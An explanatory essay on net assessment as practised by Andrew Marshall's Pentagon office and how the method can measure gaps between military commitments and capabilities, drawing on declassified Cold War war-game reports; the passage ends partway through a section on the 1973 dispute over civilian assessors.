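# Net assessment and the gap between commitments and capabilities

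## What net assessment is and which gap it can measure

Net assessment compares rivals, usually states, over the long term. An analyst compares the strengths, weaknesses and habits of both sides to work out where each stands and which way the balance is moving. The method developed in the United States during the Cold War, mainly in the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that the economist Andrew Marshall led from 1973 to 2015. The office wrote for the Secretary of Defense, and many of its papers remain classified. Its comparisons are relevant to an old worry among governments that a country has promised more than it can do, but comparing rivals is a separate task from checking whether a country can keep its promises.

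### A promise and the means to keep it

A Pentagon office oversees weapons testing so that the military services are not the only ones deciding whether their weapons are ready for use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The cut left the office's duty to oversee testing in place. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundancy, and former officials thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and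 lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

A commitment is a stated promise or task that someone may have to carry out under specified conditions. A capability is the demonstrated or well-supported ability to carry out a task against the expected opposition or difficulty. The commitment-capability gap is the shortfall between what a commitment requires in a given scenario and what is available to meet it.

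A head count alone does not establish such a gap. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that another Pentagon office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. This gives good reason for suspicion, but it is an input measure, a count of resources, and whether three or even ten people are enough depends on the size of the job. GAO's finding about the testing office is stronger evidence because it compares the staff with the work. But it concerns only the capacity to oversee, and does not show that any faulty weapon got through.

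The definition needs to specify a scenario because the same forces can be sufficient in one scenario and insufficient in another. Suppose a country has ten brigades and has promised help to two allies, each of whom would need six. It can keep either promise alone, so an analyst who checks them one at a time will find no gap. If both allies need help at once, the country is two brigades short. The idea that a country should keep its commitments and its power in balance goes back to the American journalist Walter Lippmann's 1943 book *U.S. Foreign Policy*.

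### The definitions

The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020), the directive that sets out the duties of the office's head, defines net assessment as "the comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern "the relative military capability of nations". The aim is to identify dangers and opportunities that the department's leaders should consider. The department's earlier directive, *DoDD 5111.11* (2009), has the same definition.

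Net assessment is relative. Marshall had argued as early as 1966 that nobody can estimate a country's military power except in relation to another country or alliance. The stated purpose of net assessment is limited to identifying problems, which Marshall called diagnosis. In 1973 he told the White House that the assessor should find out whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse and what causes it, and should leave the choice of remedy to the policymaker.

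Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010), a history of the method that draws on declassified papers, includes shorter definitions by two former members of Marshall's staff. Eliot Cohen, a military assistant to the director in the 1980s, calls net assessment "the appraisal of military balances". A balance here is a comparison of two sides in one region or function, such as the NATO and Warsaw Pact armies in Central Europe, or the American and Soviet nuclear forces. Stephen Rosen, who worked in the office as a civilian, calls it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war".

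Cohen's phrase is easier to remember, but a hurried reader could take it as an invitation to count tanks. Rosen's makes that misreading less likely because it covers how the sides act on each other, in peace as well as war, and because the word "establishments" includes the ministries, staffs and design bureaus behind the forces. *Assessing “Reflections on Net Assessment” by Andrew W. Marshall* (Walter, 2022) retells Marshall's example of how a count can mislead. Israel and Egypt had the same number of tanks in the 1973 war, but Israel could get a damaged tank into battle three times and Egypt only once. With equal numbers of tanks, Israel could therefore have up to three times as many entries into battle.

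### Why "net"

The usual explanation of the name comes from *Net Assessment*, a practical guide for officers (Bracken 2006). A business subtracts its costs from its gross revenue to get its net profit. Similarly, a net assessment accounts for the actions of both Red (the adversary) and Blue (one's own side) to reach an overall result.

Bracken argues that somebody has to do this deliberately because large organisations break big problems into pieces and do not reliably put them back together. In the United States, the intelligence agencies study Red, the military plans for Blue, and each guards its information. Bracken gives the example of the Soviet bomber threat in the 1950s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, took the Bison and Bear bombers at face value. A few intelligence officials knew that the engines were too unreliable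 for many of the aircraft to cross the Arctic, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling anyone. RAND's studies therefore overrated Soviet striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it. Bracken cites no document for the story, so it is better taken as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of how often it happens.

An analyst can't subtract one side's strengths and weaknesses from the other's the way an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, because submarines, training, political will and a fragile economy have no common unit. The result of a net assessment is therefore a judgement about who has the advantage, in what respect and for how long.

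### Threat estimates, systems analysis and financial audits

An intelligence threat estimate describes the adversary but not one's own side. In May 1973, Marshall proposed to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a programme of net assessments that would also cover "U.S. forces, programs, and policies". In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a book of essays on the subject, Hoffman likewise asks for "equally hard-nosed evaluations of our own strengths and weaknesses".

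Bracken's guide notes that China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later. The increase is alarming, but it describes only Red. Whether Taiwan could hold out under such an attack, or the United States could come to its aid in time, depends on shelters, air defences, stocks and distances, which a count of Chinese missiles leaves out. Information about one's own side is also harder to get. Cohen observed that the services are not always eager to give a civilian office papers that criticise their own readiness. In 1973 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Thomas Moorer, objected that civilians should not be making military assessments at all.

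Systems analysis, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Pentagon used heavily in the 1960s, looks for the best choice within a well-defined problem, such as which mix of bombers and missiles would destroy the most of a given set of targets on a given budget. Bracken complains that most of the problems net assessors take up have no clear structure at the start. He adds that systems analysts rarely allowed for bureaucratic behaviour. Soviet weapons programmes, for instance, made little sense as an efficient answer to American weaknesses, but were easier to understand if an analyst knew which design bureaus had the political influence to get more than their share of the money.

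Bracken writes as an advocate of net assessment, and his contrast with systems analysis somewhat favors his own side. Systems analysis is good at measuring the size of a shortfall once somebody has fixed the task, the enemy and the measure of success. A net assessor contributes more earlier, when it is still unclear which task deserves attention.

A financial audit checks something different again, which is whether the Pentagon presents its financial statements fairly and whether its financial systems and processes are sound. The department failed in November 2026 for the ninth year running, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). However, 14 of its 25 reporting entities passed, including a health care fund for retirees that passed for the first time. Those 14 held 56% of the department's assets and 86% of its liabilities.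 These results don't show whether American forces could defend an ally, because an army can win despite losing track of its spare parts, and a ministry with perfect accounts may have bought too few ships.

Bad records do hurt the net assessor indirectly. Rosen noted that much of the Defense Department's information about its own forces is imprecise or out of date, and half of every net assessment rests on that information. People also speak loosely of "auditing" a promise, which means starting from what someone has promised to do and looking for the means to do it, whether or not the accounts are in order.

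### The office from 1973 to its closure and return

Marshall took a master's degree in economics at Chicago in 1949 and went to RAND, where he worked mostly on the US-Soviet nuclear balance. In 1953 President Eisenhower set up a forerunner of net assessment, a small group to report on how a nuclear war might go. It sat under the National Security Council, the White House body for foreign and defence policy. McNamara, who thought the group duplicated other work, had it abolished in the mid-1960s.

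President Nixon revived the idea on 5 November 1971. He was dissatisfied with the intelligence agencies' reports on Soviet forces, and his memorandum *Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community* (1971) reformed the agencies and provided for a Net Assessment Group on the council's staff. Marshall, a consultant to the council since 1970, became the group's director that month, according to a Department of State list of officials. In 1973 he moved to the Pentagon as Director of Net Assessment. Skypek dates the appointment to 18 October, while a Department of Defense list of office-holders (2026) gives 16 November as his start date.

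He stayed until January 2015. James Baker, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, succeeded him that May. The office never grew large. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million (CNAS, 2025).

Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025, and a spokesman said the money would go to more pressing problems. In the memorandum closing the office, Hegseth also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities, as Breaking Defense reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He then restored it on a reduced budget, according to the online encyclopaedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, which relies on a Washington Post article of October 2025. The Defense Department's own list, dated August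 2026, still includes the directorship among the abolished posts and does not mention a revival.

### When a comparison of rivals measures a gap

The Pentagon's 2020 directive does not use the word "commitment" in its definition of net assessment or anywhere else. The closest it comes is one duty among a dozen, to analyse national "goals, objectives, and capabilities" on request or when the need arises. The central difficulty in using net assessment to check promises is that the method compares rivals. Its natural result is a finding that one side is ahead in some respect or is losing its lead, which is not enough to establish whether a promise is safe.

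A state's military balance with its rivals does not determine whether it has a gap between commitments and capabilities. A state much weaker than its rival may have no gap if its promise is modest, such as to deter a landing on one island by threatening heavy losses. A state stronger than any single opponent can still have a gap if it has promised more than it can do at one time.

A commitment therefore has to become a specific task before analysts can assess it. "We will defend our ally" is too vague, because an analyst needs to know who attacks, where and after how much warning, what the ally contributes, what else the same forces must do at the time, and what would count as success. Holding the border and retaking the capital after six months are both forms of defence, but they require very different forces. Each of these choices changes the size of the gap, and a government that made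 its promise vague on purpose will be reluctant to make them. Some statements are too vague to turn into tasks at all. Bracken's example is the demand for a "strong military second to none", which is so broad that hardly anyone could disagree with it.

Reputation is a poor substitute for net assessment. In October 1941, after interviewing leaders in six countries, the American journalist John Gunther wrote that everybody knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Bracken reckons it was a distant third, behind the United States and Japan. Gunther's informants were ranking powers in general, and their ranking had been right for nearly a hundred years. They had not worked out whether Britain could hold its possessions against a Japanese attack, and within a few months it proved unable to.

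Net assessment also requires opposition. Bracken thinks it is worth trying on any problem that involves competition, including the army's dealings with a contractor. The weapons-testing office is a borderline case. Its visible problem is too much work for too few people, which an analyst can measure from the workload and the staff list without a theory of a rival. Net assessment would add something if a service or a manufacturer were pressing to get a doubtful weapon approved and adapting its conduct to weaker oversight. GAO's finding of overload does not establish that, and an analyst who wanted to treat the case as a contest would have to show it separately.

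## How a net assessment is built

Net assessment has no official manual. Anyone who wants to learn the method has to piece it together from a conference paper Marshall gave in 1966, a few memoranda he wrote in the White House and the Pentagon in the 1970s, and accounts by people who worked for him or studied his office. The conference paper is the best place to start. Marshall was still at RAND, with no office to defend, and he spent most of the paper on the flaws in how people then measured military power.

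### Power against whom, and where

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that a useful measure of military power is how well one country's forces could deal with another's in particular contingencies, such as an attack across a given border. He doubted that the claim, common at the time, that American forces had become more powerful since 1960 meant much, because other countries' forces had grown as well.

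Most published comparisons listed men, divisions, ships, bombers and budgets without estimating what would happen if the two sides fought. Marshall called this "an evasion of the problem". Such lists leave out distance, bases and supplies, and can lead readers to assume that equal numbers mean equal power. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were roughly its equal on paper. Marshall still thought the lists useful as raw material for an estimate.

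Marshall knew of two attempts that went further. One was a set of maps, mainly of Asia, on which analysts worked out how many military units the United States and China could each keep supplied at a given place with the existing transport, and where the two sides were equal. Even in country as difficult as India's northern borders, that point lay well inside the Asian continent, contrary to a common opinion of the time. The other was the cost-effectiveness study, in which analysts run several possible American forces through a range of contingencies to see which does best. But one force may do better in Europe and another in Korea, so someone has to decide how likely and how important each contingency is. Marshall could suggest only subjective weights for this.

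Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive. Even if A is more powerful than B, and B is more powerful than C, A may not be more powerful than C. He gave no example, but suppose A has a large army and no ships, its neighbour B has a weak army and a good navy, and C is an island. A can overrun B, and B can blockade C, but A cannot reach C. This is a reason to distrust rankings of military powers, because the top-ranked country may be unable to meet a particular commitment.

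Alliances make the estimate harder. Marshall warned against simply adding up the members' forces, since they differ in training and support, and the members may want different things in a war. A promise to defend an ally usually relies on that ally's own troops, so this problem affects almost every commitment.

### Governments are not single decision-makers

Much of the rest of the paper is about how to predict an opponent's forces. Marshall and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed the growth of the Soviet military from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. This history did not fit analysts' usual assumption that the Soviet leadership bought the weapons its doctrine and aims required. The Soviet Union started its atomic and missile programmes under Stalin, when its military journals were stagnant. In the mid-1950s, the Soviets discussed doctrine a good deal, but their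 forces hardly changed.

Marshall's explanation was that governments are large bureaucracies whose parts compete for money and survival. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against relying on rockets, analysts treated this as his personal view of modern war, but he was probably speaking for the tank forces. A planning game at RAND supported this explanation. Players who designed Soviet or American forces got rid of old weapons much faster than real governments did, and spent less on upkeep and manpower. Marshall concluded that forecasts more than about four or five years ahead required an understanding of military organisations that nobody yet had.

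According to a 2015 article in The Diplomat, analysts had widely accepted the idea of bureaucratic politics. The article criticized headlines that still treated Russia, China or Iran as if each had a single ambition.

Marshall thought that military planners at home had similar habits. They tended to copy the enemy, for instance by answering new bombers with more bombers instead of better air defences. Copying spared them the uncertain work of calculating how a battle would go and left them free to deal with their main peacetime worry, money. Marshall thought peacetime budgets typically fell below what forces need to meet "acknowledged military needs, treaty obligations, etc." Commanders then concentrate on keeping their experienced officers and offering recruits a career.

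Marshall gave no figures for this, but if he was right, peacetime militaries normally have some gap between their commitments and capabilities. An analyst would therefore have to go beyond finding a gap and establish how large it is, whether it is growing, and which commitments it affects.

### Four questions and no recommendations

Marshall set out his idea of the method in a memorandum on the nature and scope of net assessments, written while he was running the Net Assessment Group at the White House. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, dates the memorandum to August 1972, while Skypek dates it to April 1973. In it, Marshall called for comparing each side's doctrine, training, logistics and likely effectiveness as well as its weapons and forces. He also called for comparing how each side designed and bought its weapons, since those habits affect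 what the weapons cost and how long they take to arrive.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected in September 1972 that there was no well-understood methodology for net assessments. In March 1973, Kissinger ordered a group under Marshall to define the process and discuss suitable methods by 15 May (*Program for National Net Assessment*, 1973). Marshall had told Kissinger three weeks earlier that such a group was "not likely to produce much of value" and that the real purpose of the option was to involve the main departments.

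His four questions, which date from that April, are whether a problem exists, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what causes it. They need different kinds of evidence. Nobody can say whether a problem exists without knowing what the country is trying to do. Its size depends on the scenario, and judging whether it is getting worse takes figures that go back years. The cause matters because two shortfalls of the same size can need different remedies. A bigger budget may do little for years if a navy is short of ships because its yards are slow. If the shortage comes from a rival's new missile, more ships of the same kind may only give the rival more targets.

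Marshall wanted the assessor to stop there and leave out the remedy. According to Skypek, Marshall believed that such broad questions got lost in the bureaucracy, and he wanted to give senior officials a diagnosis they would not otherwise receive. He meant net assessment to add to the government's existing analysis, not replace it. He also worried that it could get caught up in the Pentagon's internal disputes over responsibilities. Recommendations would presumably have made this worse, since an office that had called for more aircraft carriers would have had a stake in showing that the navy was weak.

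The drawback of this restraint is that the secretary learns of a problem but not what it would take to fix it. Diagnosis is also not neutral, because an office that picks two or three problems for the secretary's attention has some influence over what gets done. Watts acknowledges that the choice was a matter of judgement.

In November 1976 Marshall gave his staff a recommended format. Watts, who served two tours in the office, summarises it in four parts:

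1. a basic assessment of where the two sides stand, given their objectives
2. long-term trends and the main asymmetries
3. the main uncertainties
4. emerging problems and opportunities

There was good reason to give the uncertainties their own part. In 1970 Marshall tried to compare American and Soviet forces as a whole and ended up mostly listing the obstacles. Intelligence on Soviet logistics, training and readiness was thin or missing, and Americans had no credible way to estimate how their forces would perform against Soviet forces in a specific contingency.

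### Trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios

Skypek builds the method on four "pillars" adapted from Cohen and illustrates it with two imaginary neighbours, Green and Orange. Before using the pillars, the analyst decides whether to study a region or a function, since the choice affects which facts matter. For a contest at sea, Skypek would look at what each navy has been buying, how it plans to fight, and whether it can maintain and deploy what it owns.

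The first pillar is trends. Small yearly increases in a defence budget can add up to a great deal over a decade. Trends can also warn of a sudden change. Suppose Green spends ten years buying combat aircraft but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys the munitions. Orange has no precision weapons, so its position worsens very quickly. An analyst who had followed Green's aircraft purchases and its economy could have seen the danger coming.

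Doctrine, the second pillar, is how a military intends to use what it has. The analyst reads Green's air doctrine for signs of a shift from defence to attack, since the same aircraft could serve either purpose. Doctrine also offers clues to what a state fears and might go to war over, though Marshall's work on the Soviet journals is a reason not to use published doctrine to predict what a government will buy.

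The third pillar, asymmetries, covers the areas where one side has an advantage. Green is now stronger in the air, but Orange is stronger on land and at sea. An overall score would hide these differences. Each country will prepare for a different war and try to fight the one that suits its strengths.

The analyst uses scenarios last, to test the ideas reached so far. Skypek has the analyst extend the trends 20 to 25 years ahead and ask how the balance might look then. One common tool is a war game in which a Red team and a Blue team make decisions against each other while a Control team referees. This is partly to prevent mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that the other side thinks as we do.

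Skypek also outlines the finished document. The first half sets out the political and military context: trends, differences of doctrine, each side's perceptions and the scenarios. The second half assesses the balance itself, including strategic asymmetries, opportunities, the effect of third countries and alliances, and open questions. The first national net assessment had a similar structure. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) requested that it cover the state of the US-Soviet competition, its trends and the areas of comparative advantage. Skypek's outline has no heading for commitments. They could go under the political context, but an analyst could fill in every heading without listing what the country has promised.

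Bracken covers much of the same ground but puts more weight on time and neglect. He observes that officials tend to think in terms of the news cycle or an administration's four or eight years, and so miss slow changes. Decisions that each look sensible when made can add up to a disaster, and he recommends asking where an organisation's current trends will lead if nobody acts. The same question is useful for commitments, which governments tend to take on one at a time.

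Bracken also thinks big organisations often have no estimate of something important, which is a different failure from having a wrong one. In the 1970s he heard the strategist Herman Kahn tell a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's leading experts on how to end a nuclear war. Asked how, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days the week before, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

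### The criterion problem

These steps leave open what the analyst should measure. There is no general rule for choosing a measure of success, a difficulty that the economists at RAND called the criterion problem. Watts traces the idea to a RAND paper of January 1951, *What Is the Best System?*, which admitted to not knowing how to define and measure the usefulness of a weapon system and therefore could never identify the best one with confidence.

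Watts's first example is the Battle of the Atlantic, Germany's attempt in the Second World War to cut off Britain by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. The Allies tracked the campaign mainly by the tonnage they lost each month. In November 1942 German submarines (U-boats) sank nearly 730,000 tons of shipping across all theatres, and Germany lost only 13 boats. The British physicist Patrick Blackett wrote after the war that such losses, unless quickly checked, had seemed likely to rule out an invasion of Europe in 1943 or even 1944. Many later writers agreed that Germany had come close to winning.

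Other figures make that hard to believe. From January to April 1943 the Allies lost 264 ships, totalling 1.5 million tons, in all theatres. American yards alone built 546 ships in those months, totalling 3.5 million tons. Between January and May, 3,257 merchant ships sailed in North Atlantic convoys, and U-boats sank 131 of them, about 4%. In March, the worst of those months, more than nine ships in ten got through.

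The number of merchant ships sunk also did not show when the campaign turned. U-boats sank 20 ships from the North Atlantic convoys in February and 19 in May, but Germany lost 14 U-boats on those routes in February and 35 in May. The number of merchant ships sunk per U-boat lost fell from 5.3 in March to about 0.5 in May. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander, suspended the campaign in the North Atlantic before the end of May.

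Watts compares the monthly losses to the score in a football game, from which a spectator can see who is ahead but not why. The Atlantic figures reflected larger escorts, long-range aircraft, radar that the U-boats could not detect, and each side's ability to read some of the other's coded messages. Historians still disagree about how much the code-breaking mattered.

In 1970 the Soviet Union had slightly more long-range nuclear missiles and bombers than the United States, but the American ones carried 2.7 times as many warheads. An analyst could have reported either country as ahead, depending on whether they counted missiles and bombers or warheads.

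Watts concedes that he did not pick his cases at random, and that it may be impossible to prove strictly that no general rule exists. He needs only to show that different questions call for different measures, and the Atlantic case does that well. It also suggests that an analyst checking a promise can choose a measure by starting from the task. Britain needed cargo to arrive. The share of ships that got through and how quickly the Allies replaced their losses bear directly on that, whereas the tonnage sunk is only part of the calculation.

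### From a balance to a commitment

Neither Marshall nor Skypek left a formula for testing a promise, but one follows fairly easily from what they wrote. For each commitment, in each scenario:

gap = required means − available means

A positive result is a shortfall. If the result is zero or less, the promise is covered in that scenario. The available means are those that could arrive in time and are not in use elsewhere, usually fewer than a country owns.

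The subtraction works only for one kind of means at a time. A country with two spare divisions but too few transport aircraft still has a gap, because soldiers cannot replace aircraft. Both figures are estimates, so the result is often a range. If a task needs between five and eight divisions and six are available, the result ranges from a surplus of one division to a shortfall of two.

Simultaneity is the question of whether a country can meet several commitments at once with the same resources. Suppose a country has eight divisions, each a formation of perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, and has promised to defend two allies who would each need six. It could defend either ally alone, but defending both at once would take twelve divisions.

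| Scenario | Divisions required | Divisions available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ally attacked alone | 6 | 8 | −2 (covered) |
| Second ally attacked alone | 6 | 8 | −2 (covered) |
| Both attacked at once | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The shortfall of four divisions appears only in the third row, and it doesn't determine what would happen. The government could send six divisions to one ally and two to the other, or send four to each and perhaps fail both.

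Timing matters too. If the second war begins after the first is over, and the country lost two divisions in the first, the remaining six are just enough. If it lost three, it is one division short.

In the third row, the first war can make the second more likely. Once six of the eight divisions are fighting for the first ally, the second ally's enemy can see that only two are left and may decide to attack. An analyst who multiplies the separate probabilities of the two wars will therefore underestimate the danger.

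### When the rival changes its plans

The requirement of six divisions depends on an assumption about how the enemy would fight. Suppose the first ally's neighbour has always planned to advance along one main road, which six divisions can block. It then retrains its army to attack on three routes at once, so the defender needs three more divisions in reserve, or nine in all. The country still has eight, so it is now one short instead of having two to spare. If the new plan also gives less warning, some of the eight may not arrive in time, which would increase the shortfall.

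Marshall dealt with a real case of this kind soon after he moved to the Pentagon. In February 1974 he sent Rear Admiral Harry Train *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974), a critique of a comparison the US Navy had prepared. The Navy wanted enough shipping to supply American troops in Europe for as long as the Soviets could fight with conventional weapons. Marshall broadly agreed, but pointed out that Soviet supply arrangements suggested a plan for a war of only a few weeks. In so short a war, aircraft might have to carry much or most of the supplies. He asked whether the ships would make much difference even in a 90-day war. The evidence for such a plan was indirect, and Marshall didn't treat it as conclusive. But if the Soviets did plan for a short war, the United States could have met its shipping target and still lacked the transport it needed.

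Marshall also objected to the Navy's choice of scenario. Its analysts favored a "War at Sea", in which the two navies fought each other and neither side bombed ports. This scenario put the whole burden on the American fleet and suggested that it should buy more anti-submarine forces. Marshall thought a more plausible conflict would be a short war in Europe, a clash in the eastern Mediterranean or a limited war in the Persian Gulf. The fleet needed more numerous and flexible offensive forces for those conflicts, so even a careful calculation of the gap in a "War at Sea" would have directed money to the wrong forces.

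In the same memorandum, Marshall doubted that a navy equal to the Soviet one would be enough for American objectives. The United States had to keep the sea lanes open and project power ashore in support of its commitments, while the Soviets had "the easier role of spoilers". An even balance between the fleets could therefore leave the United States with a serious gap between its commitments and capabilities, while the Soviet Union had all it needed.

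### Can anyone check the result?

Critics have complained from the beginning that the method is too loose. Laird did so in 1972, and Admiral Moorer called the concept ill-defined in 1973. Lopez Arellano (2017), in *Net Assessment*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, found that there was still no step-by-step explanation of how to produce a net assessment, and proposed his own procedure. If two competent analysts can follow the method and reach opposite conclusions, it is hard to see how a reader could tell which of them had made a mistake.

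Marshall left the method loose on purpose. According to Watts, he often compared a net assessment to a doctoral dissertation, which has to contribute something new and can't be written by following a recipe. He preferred his staff to work out for themselves how to proceed, which frustrated many of them.

Bracken gives a better argument, based on his point that most problems net assessors take up start without a clear structure. Optimising methods need that structure, but scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement can work without it. He thinks many complex computer models are misleading, because their builders choose assumptions that make the modelling easier and seldom discuss how uncertain the relationships in them are.

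This is a good reason not to demand an algorithm, but a weaker one for accepting a conclusion on trust. A dissertation's examiners can look up its sources and question its author, whereas most net assessments have been secret. Some parts of an assessment are also structured. Once an analyst has chosen a commitment, a scenario and a measure of success, other people can check the figures and try different assumptions.

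Marshall's critique of the Navy's paper is an example of such a check. He noticed that the paper's count of offensive forces left out submarines armed with torpedoes and treated an aircraft carrier and a missile-carrying bomber as one unit each. He questioned a forecast in which a single new American missile, the Harpoon, reversed the balance, and asked whether the Soviets would let that happen without responding. The Navy had also claimed that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States, but Marshall found that from 1968 to 1972 the United States had produced 1,513,000 tons of warships and major support ships and the Soviet Union 511,000.

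## What the declassified assessments did

Marshall could find the holes in the Navy's comparison because he had the whole paper, but outsiders seldom see a complete one. The public record consists mainly of summaries, minutes of briefings and a few pages that former officials have reprinted. These sources show which questions several of the assessments addressed and often the methods they used.

### War games for the president

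The oldest series came from the group that Eisenhower set up in 1953. It first estimated how much direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to July 1955. Its report appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*. The representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to agree or disagree with the group's summary. After two changes of name, the group became the permanent Net Evaluation Subcommittee in February 1955. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs headed it, and a general ran its staff.

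The subcommittee used a war game in which staff officers played Soviet war planners, designed an attack, worked through the American retaliation and estimated the damage to both countries. The council heard the first annual report on 27 October 1955, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 263d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The report covered two imaginary wars in 1958, one in which the Soviet Union attacked without warning and another in which the United States had enough notice to put its military and civil defences on full alert.

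Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired both the Joint Chiefs and the subcommittee, told the council before the briefing not to accept all of it as fact. He said that different assumptions would produce different answers, and that it was quite reasonable to change them. He also doubted that the exercise was worth the months and money it had taken. One of the briefers then reviewed the most important assumptions, including the size of the Soviet stockpile, the effects of fallout and the length of the warning. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, added that nobody yet knew whether the Soviets would have megaton weapons, each with the force of a million tons of TNT, by 1958.

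Eisenhower was recovering from a heart attack that October, and Vice President Nixon led the discussion. The president recorded his reaction on 23 January 1956, after a report on two hypothetical nuclear wars that was probably the same study. His diary entry, which Skypek quotes, describes "practically total economic collapse" lasting at least six months to a year. The federal government was gone, and the states had to improvise a new one. About 65 percent of the population would need some kind of medical care, and most would have no chance of getting it.

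Such figures can reveal a gap between commitments and capabilities only when compared with what the government had undertaken to do. The comparison is easier for the next report because a staff summary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956), gives figures for the defence as well as the damage. In the game with full alert, 965 Soviet bombers attacked the United States. American fighters flew 3,650 sorties against them, and the defences shot down 218 bombers, less than a quarter. The Soviets still exploded 674 weapons on the country, with a total yield of 5,047 megatons. The staff drew Radford's attention to the "general ineffectiveness" of the air defences, even after reinforcement. If the commitment was to protect the country from devastation, the capabilities fell far short.

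The United States nonetheless came out ahead of the Soviet Union. After the surprise attack in the same report, the Americans and their allies still had 80% of their warheads, while the Soviets had 10% of theirs. An official who looked only at which side was stronger at the end would have been reassured, even though more than half the American population were casualties.

Radford's warning about assumptions also proved sound. The 1955 report estimated that the Soviets could deliver 700 megatons on the United States. The 1956 report raised this to about 5,000, mainly because a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet stockpile at roughly four times the earlier figure. Some of the apparent deterioration over that year was therefore a change in what Americans believed about Soviet weapons.

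*Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group that obtains government documents, summarises most of the later reports.

| Report | War set in | American deaths | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1960 | 46 million or 85 million, depending on the readiness of air defences | Both countries devastated |
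| 1958 | 1961 | 50 million of 179 million | United States |
| 1959 | 1962 | 60 million within a year | Soviet Union suffered more |
| 1961 | 1963 | 48 to 71 million | Partly deleted from the released summary |
| 1962 | 1965 | Millions | United States |
| 1963 | 1964 to 1968 | "High casualties" | Neither |

Unlike the others, the 1963 report measured a trend. The president's directive asked for simulated wars in successive years, and the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* (1963) explains that the staff gamed one for 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, with the two countries taking turns to strike first. Neither side could avoid very severe damage in any of those years, even by starting the war. President Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

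General Leon Johnson, who ran the staff, thought this made nuclear war impossible as long as rational men governed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was less comfortable, arguing that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to push the other too far. His point matters for commitments because the United States had promised to defend its European allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that promise could deter Moscow only if Moscow believed it. The staff could use war games to estimate what would happen if the United States kept its word, but not whether the Soviets expected it to.

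The studies influenced American nuclear war planning. In 1955 Radford told the council that nobody had asked the subcommittee for recommendations, but by 1957 it was recommending fallout shelters, hardened missile sites and better warning systems. The 1958 report led Eisenhower to ask which kind of retaliation would best deter the Soviets. In 1959 the staff recommended striking a mix of military and urban-industrial targets, with a 90 percent probability of achieving the planned damage to each. This mix and standard became the basis of the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, in 1960. The White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and some Army and Navy leaders thought the 90 percent standard led to far more destruction than the country needed.

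### Why McNamara ended the series

In December 1964, McNamara wrote to President Johnson that the subcommittee should be abolished because other Pentagon offices were already doing its work better, and its annual studies had been useful in 1958 but now added little. He also considered the last report an inadequate "basis for planning guidance".

James Goodby, who worked on that last report, gave the National Security Archive a different explanation in 2014. The study dealt with a military crisis in Western Europe, and the staff interviewed American commanders there. One of them, General William Quinn, questioned whether the allied forces in West Germany were in the right places to stop a Soviet attack. This implied that defending West Germany near its border without nuclear weapons would be harder than McNamara had been suggesting, and would probably cost the allies more than he had proposed.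 Goodby remembered that McNamara became visibly angry at the briefing and proposed the abolition the next day. He suspected that McNamara disliked the military having its own channel to the White House.

This is one man's recollection after about fifty years, and it is compatible with McNamara's stated reasons, since the subcommittee may have been both redundant and annoying. But the subject of the quarrel is significant because most of the earlier reports had estimated what a nuclear war would do to each side, while the last one compared a promise to an ally with the troops meant to carry it out. The shortfall it pointed to was partly one of location, so an analyst could have counted the allied divisions correctly and still missed it.

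### What comparable forces cost

When Nixon's White House revived net assessment, the military's role in it was again in dispute. In March 1973, Kissinger ordered a study in National Security Study Memorandum 178, and Marshall's group answered by proposing a standing committee to produce the assessments. Admiral Moorer responded to the proposal on 31 May by objecting to civilian assessors. He wanted the Joint Chiefs to do the work instead.

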